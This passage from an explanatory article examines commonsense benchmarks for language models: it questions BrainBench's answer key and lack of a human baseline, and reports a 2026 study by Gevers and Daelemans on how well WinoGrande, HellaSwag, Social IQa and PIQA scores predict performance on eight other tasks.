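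Tang designed the benchmark's questions to be trivially easy for people but didn't collect a human baseline to check this, and some of the answers are disputable. One question asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres away to get a boat repaired. The keyed answer is to sail, since the boat has to be there, but a boat that needs repair may not be safe to sail. In another, the internet is down, and the model should advise calling the provider instead of searching online, but many people would search on their phones. Every model got the same three questions wrong, and without human answers nobody can tell whether those questions expose a weakness in the models or are flawed.

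Tang chose the categories from known failures of language models, including collections of mistakes posted online. The score therefore measures how well models do on questions they are likely to get wrong, and shouldn't be read as their error rate on everyday questions. BrainBench comes closer than COPA to testing whether a model applies its knowledge without a hint, because a COPA item about the rental car would have to give the relevant consequence, such as the car still being in the driveway, as one of its options.

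### Predicting performance on other tasks

A benchmark with clean items and a sound answer key can still be a poor predictor of performance on other tasks. Criterion validity is the degree to which a benchmark's scores predict performance on other tasks that need the same ability. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested this for WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQa and PIQA, and for a revised version of each (WinoWhat, GoldenSwag, the filtered Social IQa and a paraphrased PIQA). They ran 23 open models from six families (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, OPT and Pythia) on all of these and on eight other tasks.

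| Task | Items | What the model has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | 192 | What a person with wrong information believes |
| TRIP | about 100 | Whether a series of physical events is plausible |
| Presupposition | 201 | What a sentence takes for granted |
| Implicature | 121 | What a speaker suggests without stating it |
| Indirect Requests | 64 | Whether a remark is really a request |
| TimeDial | 60 | Which time expression fits a conversation |
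| SARC7 | about 100 | What kind of sarcasm a remark contains |
| CEI | 31 | What a speaker feels |

They compared the models' rankings with Spearman's correlation. It is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. For n models without ties:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

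If two tests rank four models the same except that first and second place are swapped, the squared rank differences sum to 2 and Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

Models that scored high on the benchmarks also tended to score high on False Beliefs and TRIP. The correlation between WinoGrande and False Beliefs scores was 0.88. Benchmark scores also correlated positively with accuracy on SARC7, but not consistently with F1. No positive correlation was statistically reliable for CEI, Presupposition, TimeDial or Indirect Requests. Models that did well on the benchmarks tended to do worse on Implicature.

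The benchmarks would therefore be a poor guide for choosing a model for one of these tasks. A model's rank among the 23 differed by about six places, on average, between a benchmark and a task. If the two rankings were unrelated, the expected difference would be 7.7 places.

The revised benchmarks predicted performance on other tasks no better than the originals. Most of them ranked the models in nearly the same order as before, so their predictions could hardly have been much better or worse. WinoWhat changed the order, but its correlation with False Beliefs was only 0.35. Removing bad items still helps in interpreting individual wrong answers, but it doesn't make the total score more useful for choosing a model.

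A correlation between two tests may only show that some models are better at everything. Gevers and Daelemans therefore recalculated the correlations after removing what they could predict from a model's size, its family and its scores on tests of grammar, mathematics and science. None remained statistically significant, although HellaSwag's correlation with TRIP was still large. With 23 models and so many adjustments, a correlation would have to be roughly 0.5 to reach significance even in a single significance test, and they ran many. The study could therefore easily have missed a separate commonsense ability.

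Their other method, leave-one-family-out prediction, tests whether commonsense scores help with models of an unfamiliar kind:

1. Set aside all the models of one family, such as Llama 3.
2. Using the other five families, find a formula that predicts a model's score on a task from its size and its grammar, mathematics and science scores.
3. Find a second formula that also uses the commonsense scores.
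4. Predict the scores of the Llama models with both formulas, and see which comes closer to the real scores.
5. Repeat until every family has been set aside once.

Holding out whole model families matters because related models share much of their training, so fitting a formula to three Llama models would make predicting the fourth unfairly easy.

R² measures the quality of a prediction. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than predicting the average score for every model, and a negative value is worse than that. Adding commonsense scores raised R² for accuracy from −0.28 to 0.48 on False Beliefs and from 0.04 to 0.45 on TRIP. On Presupposition it reached 0.24. Predictions for Implicature, Indirect Requests and TimeDial improved on only one measure, and those for CEI and SARC7 remained worse than predicting the average.

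The adjusted correlations take a model's family into account, but the prediction formulas can't, because they are applied to families that weren't used to fit them. This may explain why the improvement for False Beliefs and TRIP seems to conflict with the adjusted correlations. A HellaSwag score may improve the predictions simply by reflecting how well a model was trained. OPT and Pythia date from 2022 and 2023 and were not trained to follow instructions, whereas the other four families date from 2024 and were. A commonsense score could reflect that difference even though model size does not.

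The study has other limits. Because CEI has only 31 items, each model's score has a margin of error of up to 18 points, which would hide all but the strongest relationships. Gevers and Daelemans scored every task by log-likelihood, but people mostly use the text that models generate. The models had between 1 and 72 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much stronger models of late 2026. The study also leaves out COPA, CommonsenseQA and Story Cloze.

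### What weak transfer could mean

Gevers and Daelemans report that an earlier study, published by Shen and Kejriwal in 2023, found that models that did well on one commonsense benchmark did not necessarily do well on others. Those models were fine-tuned and may have learned the quirks of a single benchmark. The 2026 study used models without such training, so its weak results must have another explanation.

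The benchmarks may mostly measure general ability, although that would not explain why they failed to predict several of the eight tasks. Models ranked very similarly on the four original benchmarks, with an average correlation of about 0.92, even though one is about pronouns and another about household objects. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) also found high correlations across a wider range of benchmarks on quite different subjects. In Gevers and Daelemans' study, scores on the mathematics and logic questions also predicted scores on False Beliefs.

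The other possibility is that common sense is a collection of separate abilities, so a model's knowledge of how objects behave is a poor guide to whether it understands a hint. This would explain why benchmark scores predicted performance on some tasks and not others. If so, Social IQa should also predict social tasks best, and PIQA and HellaSwag should predict physical ones best. Gevers and Daelemans found little sign of this. Overall, benchmarks correlated less strongly with tasks from their own domain than with those from other domains.

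General ability better explains what the four benchmarks have in common. The failures on the other tasks may be due to separate abilities, but small task sets and log-likelihood scoring could also have caused them. A larger study with written answers could distinguish between these explanations, and it could include COPA, CommonsenseQA and Story Cloze. It need not be expensive, since Gevers and Daelemans spent only $65 running their models.
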